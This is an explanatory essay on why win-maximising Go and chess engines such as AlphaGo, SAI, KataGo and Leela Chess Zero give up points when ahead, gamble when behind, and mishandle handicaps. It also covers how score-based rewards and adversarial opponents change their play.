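| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

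The gain in even games is within the margin of error. The gains in handicap games are larger, but the program played White and gave the handicap, so it started behind. These results mainly concern the flat bottom of the curve, where a player is far behind, and are weak evidence about slack moves by a leader.

Baudiš's value-based method brought no clear gain in the same tests. According to Wu and colleagues, each point of komi changes a value network's estimate much more than it changes playout results, so adjusting komi by one point at a time is too slow for a value network.

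### A blind count of slack moves

Morandin and colleagues wanted to measure how often a program that aims only to win plays slack moves. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so in July 2019 they used Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the published description of AlphaGo Zero. On a 9 by 9 board, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games as White against a weak version of SAI. A strong version of SAI, set to seek a high score, won 194 of 200 games as White against the same opponent.

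The team drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled the 40 games and removed the names. Without talking to each other, two strong amateurs, ranked 3 dan and 4 dan, then estimated the final score of each game and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves. Both rated their own score estimates as reliable in 32 games, and in those games their estimates differed by 0.8 points on average.

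| | SAI | Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with no suboptimal move | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Average winning margin | 16.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Average margin, reliable estimates only | 15.0 points | 6.0 points |

The paper gives a p-value of 0.013 for the difference in suboptimal moves, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 77 trials. Fisher's exact test, which is better for small samples, gives about 0.03. The difference is probably real, but the sample is only 40 games.

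The assessors counted games in which the winner played at least one suboptimal move, but they did not judge whether those moves made the win safer. The suboptimal moves in Leela Zero's nine such games could therefore reflect caution, indifference or mistakes. The two programs also had different networks and training, which could account for part of the difference.

SAI itself played slack moves when the team set it to maximize only its chance of winning. In May 2019, it played a match on the small board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, and won the first game, as White, by 2.5 points. Judging by its own evaluations, it began giving up points at move 20. The match rules then made the komi two points worse for SAI after each win. SAI won with 2 and then 4 points against it, lost with 6, and won with 6 after switching to Black. It could evidently win by more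 against this opponent than it did in the first game, but the match doesn't show whether trying to do so in that game would have been just as safe.

### Aimless play in won chess endings

Chess has no margin of victory, so a checkmate in three moves is worth the same as one in fifty. An indifferent program may therefore waste moves in a won ending by shuffling, which is chess programmers' term for moving pieces back and forth without making progress.

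*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a case where the cause is clear. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how the chess engine Stockfish rates each move, and the networks then played without any search. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100 percent chance of winning, however many moves away the mate was. The networks sort chances of winning into 128 bins, so in a strong position several moves can fall into the highest bin.

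In a game against a human, one of these networks could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. Its training had not favored faster wins. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can switch from one winning plan to another without completing either.

Such play can throw away a win. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If a program has a 0.5 percent chance of a serious error on each move, it will make at least one in about 5 percent of endings that last 10 moves and in about 26 percent of those that last 60. A cautious player would therefore choose the quick checkmate. The researchers' remedy applies when the five best moves all have predicted win chances above 99 percent. If Stockfish's estimates confirm this, the program plays the one Stockfish rates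 highest.

Version 0.25 of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, introduced a "moves left head", an extra output with which the network predicts how much longer the game will last (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). Haque (2021) describes this output as the number of plies (moves by one player) left in the game. The developers hoped that the search would use it to take shorter routes to a win and so reduce shuffling. They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that new networks would learn to avoid shuffling on their own.

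At the time of the release, the developers were only starting to train networks with this output. In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Karlson Pfannschmidt, who took part in the training, recommended settings that would make the program favour the quickest win whenever possible. He expected users to see much less shuffling in won positions, though a measured comparison would be stronger evidence. The fix does suit the diagnosed cause, because a second quantity can decide between moves whose win probabilities are practically equal.

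### Why a perfect player would not be cautious

Under perfect play, every Go position has a definite result. A player who could calculate it would give every winning move a value of 1 and every losing move a value of 0. All winning moves would be equally safe, so the player would have no risk to reduce by choosing a cautious one.

Caution depends on the player's uncertainty. A player that knew the result of every move and cared only about winning could still play slack moves, but only out of indifference. As a program becomes stronger and less uncertain, fewer of its slack moves should be cautious and more should be indifferent.

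In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with perfect play on endgame puzzles made up of many small, separate areas, which an exact solver can work out completely. In 345 positions, one move was locally the most valuable, meaning that it improved its own part of the board more than any other move would. After a short search, KataGo always chose a move that kept the best possible result, but it chose the most valuable move only 73.8 percent of the time. In a second set of 125 positions, it kept the best possible result 97.6 percent of the time and chose the most valuable move 85.0 percent of the time. Husna and Müller concluded that KataGo seems to concentrate on finding any win.

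The less valuable moves were not slack in the strict sense, because they did not change the result against perfect play. But they suggest that KataGo distinguishes poorly among winning moves, even though it gets some reward for score. Uncertainty was also still justified, since KataGo won 90.8 percent of the theoretically won games it played against the solver from the second type of position.

### A test for a single move

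In November 2019, a Go player called Gomoto started a forum discussion titled *Score mean versus probability*. Another player, Bill Spight, wrote there that nobody had ever proved the usual defence of slack moves, which is that programs give up points to secure the win. He described a position in which the program Elf recommended fighting for a third of a point when it could have won a larger fight and removed any doubt about the result. Elf would have won either way, but a cautious player would have settled the game, so this looks like indifference.

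An analyst can check a slack move by using a program such as KataGo to compare it with the move that would have kept the most points. For each candidate, KataGo estimates the win probability, the expected lead in points and the standard deviation of the final score.

| Win probability of the slack move | Expected margin | Spread | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly higher than the alternative | Lower | Usually lower | Caution |
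| Equal within noise, and close to 100% | Lower | No consistent change | Indifference |
| Clearly lower than the alternative | Lower | Any | Mistake |

By this test, the leader in the normal model was cautious when it gave up 4 points to halve the spread, because that raised its chance of winning. A leader that drops from 40 points to 36 without changing the spread is indifferent, because its chance of winning barely changes.

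Comparing the position before and after a slack move helps, but is not enough to tell caution from indifference, because both leave the win probability about the same. The estimate before the move already assumes that the program will play well, so if the best move is a cautious one, playing it barely changes the win probability. It lowers the expected lead only if the earlier estimate had counted on keeping the points. Comparing the move with the alternative separates the two cases, because passing up a cautious move would have lowered the chance of winning.

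The alternative to a slack move needs a proper search before the two can be compared. In an example from KataGo's documentation, the program spends 495 of 500 visits on one move and only one or two on each of the others, so its estimates for the others are unreliable. An analyst can instead restrict the search to one move at a time and give each the same number of visits. Repeating both searches shows how much the estimates vary by chance, and a difference between the moves that is smaller than this variation is not evidence of caution.

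KataGo's documentation says that the reported standard deviation is much too high, but it can still show which of two moves leaves more uncertainty. KataGo also reports a "utility" that combines winning with score. Because this rewards points, it would count against any slack move, so a test for caution should use the win probability alone.

A program can give several moves high and nearly equal win probabilities even when some of them lose. In one of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo gave high win probabilities to losing moves and failed to distinguish them from the winning ones, so the choice looked unimportant even though it decided the game.

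Spight also pointed out that a program's win probability assumes an opponent that plays like the program, so both sides in its calculations may miss the same threat. Even if the test shows that a move was cautious by KataGo's estimates, a different opponent might find the supposedly safer position easier to attack. KataGo's estimates also can't explain why AlphaGo chose a move, because AlphaGo may have evaluated the position differently. An analyst would need AlphaGo's own estimates for both the move it played and the one it passed up.

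## What happens when the program is behind or misjudges the position?

A program that counts only wins ignores the margin whether it is ahead or behind, so a loss by half a point and a loss by a hundred both score −1. When the program is behind, invading territory it probably can't hold may win the game, and a failed invasion only makes it lose by more, which doesn't lower its score. This explains the second half of Coulom's title, "Lose by a lot".

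An amateur of 5-dan strength, posting as macelee, described games against Crazy Stone in a forum thread begun by Uberdude (2016), *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* Once macelee led by a few points, the program would start playing moves that made no sense to a human player, and it ended up losing by more than 100 points.

Losing by 100 points is no worse than losing by 5 if the wild moves had some chance of working. Many of Crazy Stone's had no chance, because any competent opponent could see how to answer them. AlphaGo, a far stronger program, played a series of similar moves in the only game it lost to Lee Sedol.

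### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

The game took place in Seoul on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games and was playing Black. Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, so that the result would depend on one large fight rather than many small exchanges, which AlphaGo handled extremely well. By move 76, commentators had begun to think Lee was losing. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre.

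AlphaGo had put the chance that Lee would play this move at less than 1 in 10,000, according to a forum member's account of an interview with Hassabis. The account appears in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread with posts by Solomon and Kirby. The figure probably came from the policy network, which guides the search, so AlphaGo would have spent almost no simulations on the wedge before Lee played it.

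This helps explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but not why it answered badly once Lee had played it. AlphaGo spent about a minute on its reply, as it did on most moves. Solomon, a 5-dan amateur, argued that a different reply, one point away, would have left Lee worse off. The professional commentator An Younggil said he had not seen that reply while watching. Lee's move may therefore have won the game only because AlphaGo answered it wrongly.

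During the game, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", according to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*. He then said the mistake itself came at move 79. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his later explanation that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70 percent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

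AlphaGo thus chose moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 while its value network still rated Black, its own side, as ahead, so its objective gave it no reason to gamble. It began gambling when that estimate fell. From move 87 to move 101, it played a run of very bad moves, which the commentator David Ormerod considered typical of Monte Carlo programs. Lee was ahead by move 92, and An named Black's move 105 as the one that lost the game. If he was right, the game was not yet lost at move 87, and AlphaGo's attempts to recover were much of the reason it lost. It played well again between moves 131 and 141, but too late to save the game. The program was set to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 percent, and it did so after move 180.

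*Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017) reports the DeepMind team's comments at the press conference afterwards. Hassabis said AlphaGo had estimated that it was doing very well in the middle of the game. Silver said that because AlphaGo learned for itself, it might have "holes in its knowledge" that only a very strong player could find.

In a talk in Leiden that June, Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, suggested two possible causes. The correct answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. Notes on the talk appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover. Huang said that the newest version answered move 78 correctly, and the note-taker gathered that DeepMind had fixed this mostly through more training.

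A program can report the same steady win probability whether it is giving up stones for good reason or has overlooked a threat. When AlphaGo let a group die in game 5, Fan took the steady estimate as a sign that the program was not confused as it had been in game 4. But the estimate had also been steady at move 79 of game 4, and it showed a problem only eight moves later.

### Choosing among losing moves

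A program that could calculate the result of each move, and assumed that its opponent would always reply correctly, would have no basis for choosing among winning moves or among losing ones. This is a bigger problem when the program is behind, because it then needs its opponent to make a mistake, and some losing moves make a mistake much more likely than others. A program that is ahead can choose randomly among winning moves and still win.

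Real programs allow for mistakes, because their playouts and self-play games contain them, but these are the program's mistakes rather than the opponent's. In Uberdude's thread, the programmer lightvector, who later created KataGo, explained how this misled the programs of the time. Their playouts resembled hurried games between weak amateurs. The simulated players missed obvious threats almost as often as subtle ones, whereas human players rarely miss obvious threats.

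Suppose a trailing program can either set a subtle trap, which a strong opponent would miss one time in eight, or make a crude threat, which the same opponent would miss one time in ten thousand. If the simulated opponent misses the trap in 30 percent of playouts and the threat in 35 percent, the program chooses the threat, which has the higher estimated chance of winning, and gives up nearly all of its real chance.

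The further behind the program is, the bigger the mistake it needs from its opponent, and humans avoid big mistakes more easily. Based on years of watching such programs play opponents of similar strength, lightvector gave rough figures for how their play changed.

| Position | Playouts won | Real chance of winning | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly behind | 40–50% | Usually lower than the playouts suggest | Fairly good, keeps the position complex |
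| Clearly behind | 30–45% | 5–20% with good active play | Often poor |
| Far behind | Below 30% | Close to zero | Desperate, but no other move works either |

The error does the most harm in the middle row, because in the top row the program has real complications to choose from, and in the bottom row a sensible move would lose as well. Mike Novack, another member of the forum, argued that the strange moves in hopeless positions are a failure to resign, and that a move with a 0.01 percent chance of winning is still better than resigning if the program's only aim is to win. He added that the right moment to resign depends on the opponent, since a weak player may make a mistake that a strong one never would.

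Neural networks reduced the problem but didn't remove its cause. A policy network trained to imitate strong players suggests fewer absurd moves, so the search spends less time on them. AlphaGo had such a network in Seoul and still played moves 87 to 101. Its crude playouts may have contributed, although DeepMind didn't mention them in its comments on the game.

### Giving a handicap to a weaker player

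A strong player who gives a handicap starts far behind but may still be the favourite, because the weaker player will lose points throughout the game. Human teachers know this, so they usually play patiently, keeping the position complicated enough for mistakes and avoiding moves that a correct reply would punish.

A program that assumes an opponent of its own strength does not account for those mistakes. In the normal model, if the handicap leaves White an expected 30 points behind an equal opponent, with a spread of 12, White's estimated chance of winning is Φ(−30/12), or 0.6 percent. But if the actual opponent is weak enough to lose 30 points more than White over the rest of the game, the real expected margin is zero and the real chance of winning is 50 percent.

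The wrong estimate also leads to wrong moves. Suppose White can make an overplay, a move too ambitious for the position, which loses 10 points on average and raises the spread to 18.

| | Program's estimate | Real chance against the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Patient move | 0.6% | 50.0% |
| Overplay | 1.3% | 28.9% |

The overplay doubles the program's estimated chance and cuts its real chance by more than a third.

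The model is a simplification, since a weaker opponent's mistakes would also change the spread, and overplays sometimes work better against weak players. But it explains why programmers treated handicap games as a special problem and tried dynamic komi in them. Huang said in Leiden that DeepMind did not use a special approach for handicap games, according to the notes in wineandgolover's thread.

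A more direct remedy is to tell the program that its opponent is weaker. KataGo's training includes self-play games in which one side searches more than the other, and its network receives the size of this advantage as an input. When KataGo gives a handicap, the user can set this input in KataGo's favour, and the network then estimates its chances against an opponent who searches less. This only approximates a human amateur, who makes different kinds of mistakes from KataGo with a short search.

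The Leela Chess Zero project applied the same idea to chess with bots that play people online after starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. An engine that assumed perfect replies would evaluate a game without its queen as lost from the first move. These bots use networks trained for such starting positions, with settings that assume a weaker opponent, so they can favor moves that keep pieces on the board and give the human difficult choices.

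### Spare points as insurance

A program that is ahead also depends on accurate estimates. A program that gives up points until it leads by only half a point will lose if it has overcounted its lead by a single point. Go programmers and players argued for years about whether a program should keep some extra points in case of such errors.

Those in favour could point to games that programs had led and then lost. In Uberdude's thread, macelee described a game from the summer of 2016 in which the program Zen received two handicap stones from the Chinese professional Li Yuanqun, led for most of the game and lost because of one silly endgame move. The same thing seemed to happen to a stronger version of Zen against Park Junghwan, one of the world's best players, at the World Go Championship. Zen was ahead by about the size of komi, according to the professional Kim Jiseok. It then lost part of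 its lead, probably through slack moves, and near the end misjudged the status of some stones at the top of the board. Differences between the Chinese and Japanese rules added to the confusion.

The account of Zen's game against Park comes from the thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, which includes posts by Spight and Novack and arguments from both sides. Robert Jasiek, who favoured keeping points, argued that AlphaGo's search has holes, as move 79 had shown. He reasoned that since nobody can tell in advance when one will cause a mistake, the program should play the endgame as accurately as possible so that it has a better position when that happens. Spight preferred to limit the largest possible error in the evaluation, which he found easier to do in points than in probabilities.

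Spight's example was AlphaGo's move 264 in the fifth game against Lee. By his count, AlphaGo chose a play worth 1 point over a similar one worth 1.25. The choice did not affect the result and may not even have lost AlphaGo a point. But Spight thought the larger play might never be worse, whatever the rest of the board looked like, in which case AlphaGo gained nothing by choosing the smaller one.

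The usual reply was that a correct win probability already includes the risk of a mistake. If a lead of half a point is dangerous, a program with accurate estimates will give it a lower chance of winning than a lead of five points, so it will keep the points without an extra rule. In the same thread, lightvector added that slack moves never lose a game on their own. A program gives up needed points only when it wrongly estimates that it can win without them, so correcting the estimate is enough to prevent the loss. Programmers had also found that their programs won more often when they maximized wins than when they maximized expected points.

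As evidence, he said he had rarely seen a strong program lose to an equal opponent when it was winning at the start of the endgame. Such programs secure the territory they need and let the rest go. Human players keep a few points in reserve partly because they may have miscounted, but a program doesn't miscount its expected score in that way. The exceptions he had seen came from complicated races between groups to capture each other, positions where neither side can safely attack, and clever moves that the program had missed.

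The disagreement is largely about whether the estimate accounts for mistakes the program can't see itself making. A correct probability would, but the estimate of a network trained by self-play may not. If both players in a training game overlook the same threat, neither carries it out, and the player who was in danger goes on to win. The network then learns that such positions are safe, so its estimate allows only for the kinds of mistakes that self-play punishes.

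How much the spare points are worth then depends on the size of the error. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a program has overcounted its lead by anything from 0 to 10 points, with every amount equally likely. A lead of half a point survives 5 percent of these errors, and a lead of 5.5 points survives 55 percent. The five extra points raise the chance of winning by

0.02 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

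A program should keep spare points if doing so adds less than one percentage point of risk elsewhere. Zen's misjudgment against Park seems to have been small enough for the points it gave up earlier to matter. But five spare points won't save a program that has failed to see that a group worth 40 points is dead, and they would do little for one that loses a major fight in the centre.

A forum member called uPWarrior proposed that when two moves have almost the same win probability, for example within 0.01 percent, the program should play the one that keeps more points. This would stop the program from giving up points for almost no gain in win probability. It would leave most cautious moves alone, because they raise the win probability by more than that. The proposal doesn't conflict with lightvector's argument, which was mainly about where programmers should spend their effort. Improving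 the program's judgment is the better long-term repair, but current programs still have errors that nobody has found.

Spight suggested checking programs' estimates by having them evaluate positions from professional games and comparing the probabilities with how often each side went on to win. His impression was that programs judged positions better after 100 moves than after 200, and that late in the game they underestimated the leader's chances. If so, a program that was ahead would overestimate its risk of losing and sometimes give up points to protect a lead that was already safe.

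### Opponents trained to find the errors

Zen and AlphaGo lost to people who were trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at settings that made it stronger than any human.

The adversaries are weak at Go, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that human amateurs beat them easily. They beat KataGo by leading it into positions where it makes a serious blunder. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a large group of stones in a closed loop and does not detect that the opponent is surrounding it. By the time its estimate falls, it can no longer save the group.

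In games like these, a few spare points would make no difference. Under Chinese rules, a captured stone loses its owner one point and gains the opponent one, so losing a group of 30 stones changes the margin by about 60. KataGo would have needed to protect the group, but a program does that only if it estimates that the group is in danger, so its caution depends on the same estimate that failed.

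Wang and colleagues also found that the attack worked against other very strong Go programs without further training against them. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat such programs consistently without help from a computer. The weakness therefore seems to come from how these programs learn, not from one faulty network.

KataGo's developer tried to fix it by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests the results with new versions of the looping attack. In the table, a visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a longer search for each move.

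| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May version had trained on positions from the adversary that beat the December version, but it lost to another adversary that attacked with a larger loop. The adversaries' win rates are well below the original 97 percent, and the paper suggests that the extra training makes attacks harder and may narrow their range. Even a very long search did not remove the weakness. Search can correct a wrong estimate only if it reaches the position where the mistake becomes visible, and the network that misjudges the group also selects which moves to search.

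The original AlphaGo position shows the same difficulty. A Go player later gave an early version of Leela Zero the position before White's move 78 and let it run for about five million playouts, but it never considered the wedge.

At DeepMind, Silver called such errors delusions. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he said that the team had gathered 100 positions that AlphaGo persistently misjudged. AlphaZero eventually judged all of them correctly, without any training aimed at those positions. When the team retrained the program from new random weights, it corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver took this as a reason to trust self-play to find and correct a program's mistakes.

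KataGo also learned through long self-play, and still had a weakness that its ordinary opponents had not exposed. The 100 positions were errors that DeepMind already knew about, whereas an adversary searches for new ones. A program's estimate that it has a 95 percent chance of winning can be right on average over the games it plays against itself and still be wrong in nearly every position that an adversary reaches, because the adversary seeks out positions that the program misjudges.

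## What changes when a program plays for margin?

A program that counts only wins will not give up any chance of winning for points, however many. To make it play for margin, programmers have to decide how much chance of winning a point is worth. If the reward is the score, turning a loss by half a point into a win by half a point is worth one point, the same as turning a win by 20 into a win by 21. Programmers have tried this extreme, and have also tried milder versions in which points count only a little, or only when the program is ahead.

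### Why early programs stopped averaging scores

The first Monte Carlo Go programs played random games to the end and chose the move with the highest average score. With averaged scores, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. By the time Coulom presented Crazy Stone in 2007, it counted wins instead. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, score is a less robust reward than winning, and the strongest programs have generally counted wins since the founding papers on the method.

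Suppose one move wins by half a point in 95 percent of playouts and loses by 10 in the rest, for an average score of about zero. Another move wins by 60 points in 20 percent of playouts and loses by 10 in the rest, for an average of +4. A program that maximizes its average score picks the second move and usually loses.

A few freak playouts can also easily distort an average score. If a group of 30 stones dies through a random blunder, the margin changes by about 60 points. One such blunder in 100 playouts shifts the average score by 0.6 points, which is enough to change how two endgame moves rank, but it shifts the win rate by at most one percentage point.

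Programs that counted only wins gave up points when ahead and sometimes lost games they should have won. Besides dynamic komi, some programmers used the margin as a tiebreaker. They let the win or loss determine 90 percent of a playout's value and an S-shaped function of the margin determine the other 10 percent. No gain in margin can then make up for a drop of more than about 11 percentage points in the win rate.

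These lessons came from programs whose semi-random playouts often killed large groups by accident. A neural network trained by self-play evaluates positions far better, so averaging scores might have worked for the programs that followed AlphaGo.

### Leela Zero Score

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* describes a direct test. The researchers adapted Leela Zero to a 9 by 9 board and trained its network to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. They called the result Leela Zero Score. The rest of the training followed the AlphaGo Zero method, and a new network still replaced the old one based on games won, not points scored.

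Leela Zero Score learned to play sensible Go, but a strong amateur beat it 14 games to 1. The researchers also matched it against networks from SAI, which had trained on wins and losses and had known Elo ratings. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 in a single game. The program won 98.5 and 92.5 percent of its games against two weak networks, 48 percent against one rated about 3,000 and 15.5 percent against one rated about 3,500.

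SAI's best networks were much stronger than that. The researchers put the final gap between the two programs at about 1,500 Elo points, which would mean that Leela Zero Score beats the best SAI network about once in 5,600 games. This figure is an extrapolation and may be too high. By the Elo formula, a program that wins 48 percent of its games against one opponent should win only about 5 percent against another rated 500 points higher, but Leela Zero Score won three times that share.

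Its style showed some of the faults expected of a program that plays for points. It overreached in balanced positions. A strong amateur who analysed its play also found that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chance of winning.

It is harder to tell how much of the weakness came from playing for margin. Training stalled early: the researchers enlarged the network for the last time after 900,000 self-play games, and the next 400,000 games brought no relevant improvement. A poorly trained network will lose games whatever it is trained to maximize. SAI also differs from Leela Zero in ways other than the reward. Its network learns a whole win curve, and some of its training games start from the middle of other games with an adjusted komi.

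The stall cannot explain the whole gap, since SAI was already about 1,500 points ahead after 200,000 games, and the two programs then improved at roughly the same rate. But poor learning could still have caused the early gap. Morandin and colleagues had expected score to make a poor reward, and suggested that it would make training unstable because a single point can change the winner. If so, Leela Zero Score may have misjudged positions as well as valuing them differently.

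In theory, rewarding margin instead of wins should do no harm. A perfect player who maximizes the margin wins every winnable game, because any positive margin is a win. As with caution, the difference appears only when the player is uncertain. The revised version of *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* confirms one result of the normal model by proving that, in games with random events, a player who maximizes wins seeks a wider spread of scores when behind. A player who maximizes the average score has no such preference. The researchers then proposed that uncertainty about a position acts like chance in a game like Go, and checked this in AlphaZero-like software with a human expert's help.

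SAI allows a cleaner test of playing for margin, in which the trained network stays the same and only the program's objective during play changes.

### Making SAI underrate its lead

SAI's network gives the chance of winning with any number of imaginary bonus or penalty points, so the program can search as if the score were different. Morandin and colleagues control this with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ, where μ is never larger than λ.

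Suppose the network puts the chance of winning from the current position at p. SAI finds the number of imaginary points that would change this chance to

λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × p,

and does the same with μ. It then judges every position in its search by the average height of the win curve between these two numbers of points. With both settings at 0, there are no imaginary points and SAI plays normally. With both at 1, it always searches as if the game were even. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, it averages over everything from the real score to an even game.

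The effect on a comfortable leader is large. The table uses a lead of 10 points and the same steepness, β = 0.5, as the earlier example of a flat win curve.

| λ | μ | Imaginary penalty | Value of the position | Cost of giving up one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 99.3% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1 | 0 | Average over 0 to 10 points | 86.3% | 5.5 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | 10 points | 50.0% | 12.2 percentage points |

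The team tested these settings with three strong networks on the 9 by 9 board. Each played 400 games per setting, half with each colour, against several opponents. The opponents included the same network playing only to win and a much weaker network, which the team judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. In some tests, SAI switched to the greedy setting only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50 or 70 percent.

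Each cell below gives the share of games won and the average margin of those wins, averaged over the three networks.

| Setting | White, equal opponent | Black, equal opponent | White, weak opponent | Black, weak opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play (λ = 0, μ = 0) | 69.2%, by 8.9 | 30.0%, by 11.1 | 97.2%, by 7.5 | 97.2%, by 17.4 |
| Mild greed (λ = 1, μ = 0), always on | 57.3%, by 13.6 | 11.5%, by 10.7 | 96.5%, by 16.6 | 89.7%, by 27.2 |
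| Mild greed, only above 50% | 60.8%, by 18.8 | 29.3%, by 15.6 | 95.5%, by 23.5 | 96.2%, by 34.7 |
| Mild greed, only above 70% | 64.3%, by 15.3 | 32.0%, by 14.5 | 95.8%, by 21.3 | 96.7%, by 33.0 |
| Full greed (λ = 1, μ = 1), always on | 43.8%, by 15.5 | 0.5%, too few wins | 80.8%, by 31.2 | 60.2%, by 28.0 |

Full greed reduced wins in every column. The network was the same throughout, so bad training can't explain these losses, though it might explain Leela Zero Score's. Against an equal opponent, White went from winning more than two games in three to losing more than half.

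Morandin and colleagues had predicted two reasons for this. A program that underrates its lead chooses riskier moves that promise more points over solid ones. A program that is behind overrates its chances, so it doesn't look for the complications it needs.

The second error probably explains why Black's results collapsed. SAI's estimate of a fair komi on this board is 7 points, so Black starts half a point behind at the actual komi of 7.5. A normal program in that position will take a risk to get ahead, but a fully greedy one searches as if the game were even and may hold on to its points until it loses narrowly. When the team turned greed off for positions where the chance of winning was below 50 percent, Black's results returned to about their normal level.

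The margins in the table cover only the games SAI won, so they do not show whether greed gained more points overall. Against an equal opponent, it probably did not. In normal play, White's wins contributed about 0.692 × 8.9 = 6.2 points per game. With full greed, they contributed 0.438 × 15.5 = 6.8, but White lost 56 percent of its games instead of 31 percent. Unless those losses were much narrower than usual, full greed lowered White's average score as well as its win rate.

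Against the weak network, greed clearly raised White's average score. White's wins brought in about 25 points per game instead of 7. Even if White had lost its other games by the whole board, its average would have been about 11 points, still higher than in normal play. Full greed was therefore the better choice against this opponent for someone who cared only about points, but not for someone who cared only about winning.

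Mild greed above 50 percent was a much better trade-off. As White against the weak network, it added 16 points to the average win and lowered the win rate by 1.7 percentage points. With about 600 games in each cell, a drop that small could easily be chance. Against an equal opponent, the same setting added 9.9 points and lowered White's win rate by 8.4 percentage points. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, although the three networks differed widely.

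This suggests that many of SAI's slack moves against the weak network did little to protect its wins. If they had mostly reduced risk, a program that stopped playing them should have lost noticeably more games. Against an equal opponent, some of the points White normally gave up probably did make its wins safer. A stronger opponent keeps the result in doubt for longer, so the leader has more risk to reduce.

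Treating a game as closer than it is can even help a program that is far behind, if its opponent is weak. In the hardest test, the strong networks played White with a komi of 6.5 against a weak network that started with two stones on the board. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5 percent of these games in normal play, but 12.0 and 22.5 percent with λ at 0.5. The team wanted to find out whether a program that overrates its chances would keep playing solidly until the weaker side made a mistake. The win rates fit that idea but do not show how White played. The third network, which had won more often in normal play, did not improve, and with smaller handicaps the effect was inconsistent. Raising λ to 1 never helped further.

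The team was much more careful with greed during training, because high values of λ and μ appeared to weaken the networks. Self-play games mostly used a λ of 0 or 0.1 and a μ of 0, so SAI learned almost entirely by playing to win and played for points only afterwards. The team turned greed off completely for matches against strong human players, where winning was the priority.

### KataGo's small reward for points

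KataGo has a reward for points during both training and play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives two reasons for it, which are to make the program more useful for analysing human games and to improve its play in handicap games. If x is the final margin and b is the width of the board, KataGo maximizes the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is an S-shaped curve that rises from −c to +c, so c limits how much points can matter. In the main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

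The curve is steepest at x₀, which KataGo sets before each search to the margin its network predicts from the current position. If x₀ stayed at zero, one more point would be worth about 0.1 percentage points of win probability to a program leading by 40 points on a full-size board. With the curve recentred, the same point is worth about 0.7 percentage points, as much as in an even game.

Suppose KataGo can gain 10 points for certain, with c at 0.4 and b at 19. The second term rises from zero to

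0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(10/19) = 0.123.

The first term rises by 2 units from a certain loss to a certain win, so each percentage point of win probability adds 0.02. The 10 points add 0.123, so KataGo would give up at most 0.123 / 0.02, or about 6 percentage points, of its chance of winning to get them.

| Certain gain | Worth in win probability |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 points | 6.2 percentage points |
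| 20 points | 10.3 percentage points |
| 40 points | 14.4 percentage points |
| Upper limit | 20 percentage points |

Because the curve flattens, large gains count for less per point than small ones. A sure gain of 10 points is worth 6.2 percentage points, but a one-in-four chance of gaining 40 is worth only 3.6, although the two are equal on average. KataGo therefore has little reason to chase unlikely big wins, which ruined programs with averaged scores. The curve also flattens on the losing side, so a small risk of losing many points counts for less than its average would suggest, unless losing those points would also lose the game, in which case the first term applies in full.

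The earlier examples of a cautious leader and an indifferent one show how this reward affects slack moves. The cautious leader could keep a lead of 10 points with a spread of 10, or raise its chance of winning by 4.4 percentage points by giving up 4 points to reduce the spread to 5. If KataGo's network predicted a lead of 10, losing those points would lower its reward by the equivalent of about 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, so it would still play the cautious move. The indifferent leader dropped from 40 points to 36 at the same spread, which barely changed its chance of winning. The same drop would lower KataGo's reward by the equivalent of about 2.2 percentage points, so KataGo would keep the 4 points.

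A small reward for points can thus remove much of a program's indifference to the margin while leaving most of its caution. Some caution is still lost. If the slack move in the first example had raised the chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, KataGo would have chosen the move that scored more points.

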